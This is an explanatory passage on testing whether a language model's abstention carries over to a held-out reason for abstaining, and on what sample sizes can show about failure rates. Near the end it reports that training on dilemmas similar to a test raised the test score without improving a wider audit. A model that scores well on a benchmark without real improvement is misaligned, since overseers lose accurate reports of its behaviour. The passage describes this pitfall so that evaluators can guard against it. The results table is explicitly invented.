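A developer can test whether abstention carries over to a new reason for abstaining by leaving each reason out of training in turn. The six reasons could be knowledge gaps, false premises, missing details, undecided future events, missing tools and insufficient documents. For each reason, the developer would collect 1,200 pairs of requests for training and 300 separate pairs for testing. Each pair would contain one request that calls for abstention and a closely matched request that the model can answer.

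1. Test the original model on all six kinds, without inviting it to abstain.
2. Train one copy on 1,000 pairs of every kind, 6,000 in all. Its results show what the model can learn when nothing is missing.
3. Train another copy on every kind except missing details, with 1,200 pairs of each. The total is again 6,000, so a worse result can't come from having fewer examples.
4. Test this copy on the 300 pairs with missing details, and count both missed abstentions and false ones.
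5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with each of the other five kinds left out.

The table shows invented results for missing details. The last three rows are different ways the copy from step 3 might turn out.

| Model | Abstains when the detail is missing | Abstains when the detail is there | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Trained on all six kinds | 85% | 8% | 2.4 |
| Missing details left out, outcome A | 70% | 8% | 1.9 |
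| Missing details left out, outcome B | 22% | 5% | 0.9 |
| Missing details left out, outcome C | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |

In outcome A, the model learned something from the other five kinds that helps it detect missing details. In outcome B, it learned rules that don't apply to missing details. In outcome C, recall tripled only because the model abstains more readily.

The result depends on how the developer divides up the kinds. Missing details and insufficient documents both involve absent information, so leaving out only one may be too easy, and leaving out both would be harder. Such groupings may be unreliable, though. In the Tülu results, training on unclear requests did not prevent a decline on problems with missing facts, although a person might group the two together.

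The rest of the training data also needs checking. If it contains refusals for missing details, that kind of case hasn't been left out of training. If it contains thousands of requests with missing details that all get confident answers, the experiment instead tests whether abstention can overcome that training. A finished chat model has usually had some abstention training already, so a base model is a better starting point.

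The experiment requires training seven copies of the model, which is practical for a model of a few billion parameters. For the largest models, a developer might leave out only two or three kinds, choosing those where a wrong answer would do the most harm. None of the published abstention experiments described above follows this design, though each part of it appears in at least one of them.

### What 300 test cases can establish

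If the trained model abstains correctly on all 300 requests of the omitted kind, the developer can conclude only that its failure rate on such requests is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A model with a 1% failure rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300, and a model with a higher failure rate would have a smaller chance.

More generally, no failures in *n* cases puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n*:

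| Cases with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that fails on one request in twenty could get a perfect score on samples the size of those in the *TIAR* comparison, which had about 20 to 60 questions. With 300 cases, a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and three failures raise it to about 2.6%. To show a limit of 1% for each of the six kinds, with 95% confidence that all six limits hold, the developer needs about 480 cases of each kind without a failure.

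The calculation assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the requests the developer cares about. Three hundred rewordings of eight questions are closer to eight independent cases than to 300, and eight successes only lower the limit to about 31%. Yin's 40 scored responses to eight tasks have the same weakness.

The scoring also has to be accurate enough to detect rare failures. AbstentionBench's automatic judge agrees with people 88% of the time, so it would misjudge about 36 of 300 responses, far more than the three failures that a 1% failure rate would produce. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below 1% therefore needs people to read the responses.

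The limit applies only to the kind of case tested. Three hundred successes on requests with missing details don't limit the failure rate on requests with false premises. They don't limit the rate of false abstentions either, which must be counted separately on the answerable twins. A limit measured on neat, single-sentence requests may not hold when a long message about the dog leaves out its weight.

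A developer who finds failures will naturally add similar cases to the training data and run the test again. The new score then measures how the model handles a kind of request it has practised. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score without improving results on the wider audit. Developers can guard against this by keeping at least one kind of unanswerable request, with its answerable twins, out of every round of training until the model is finished.
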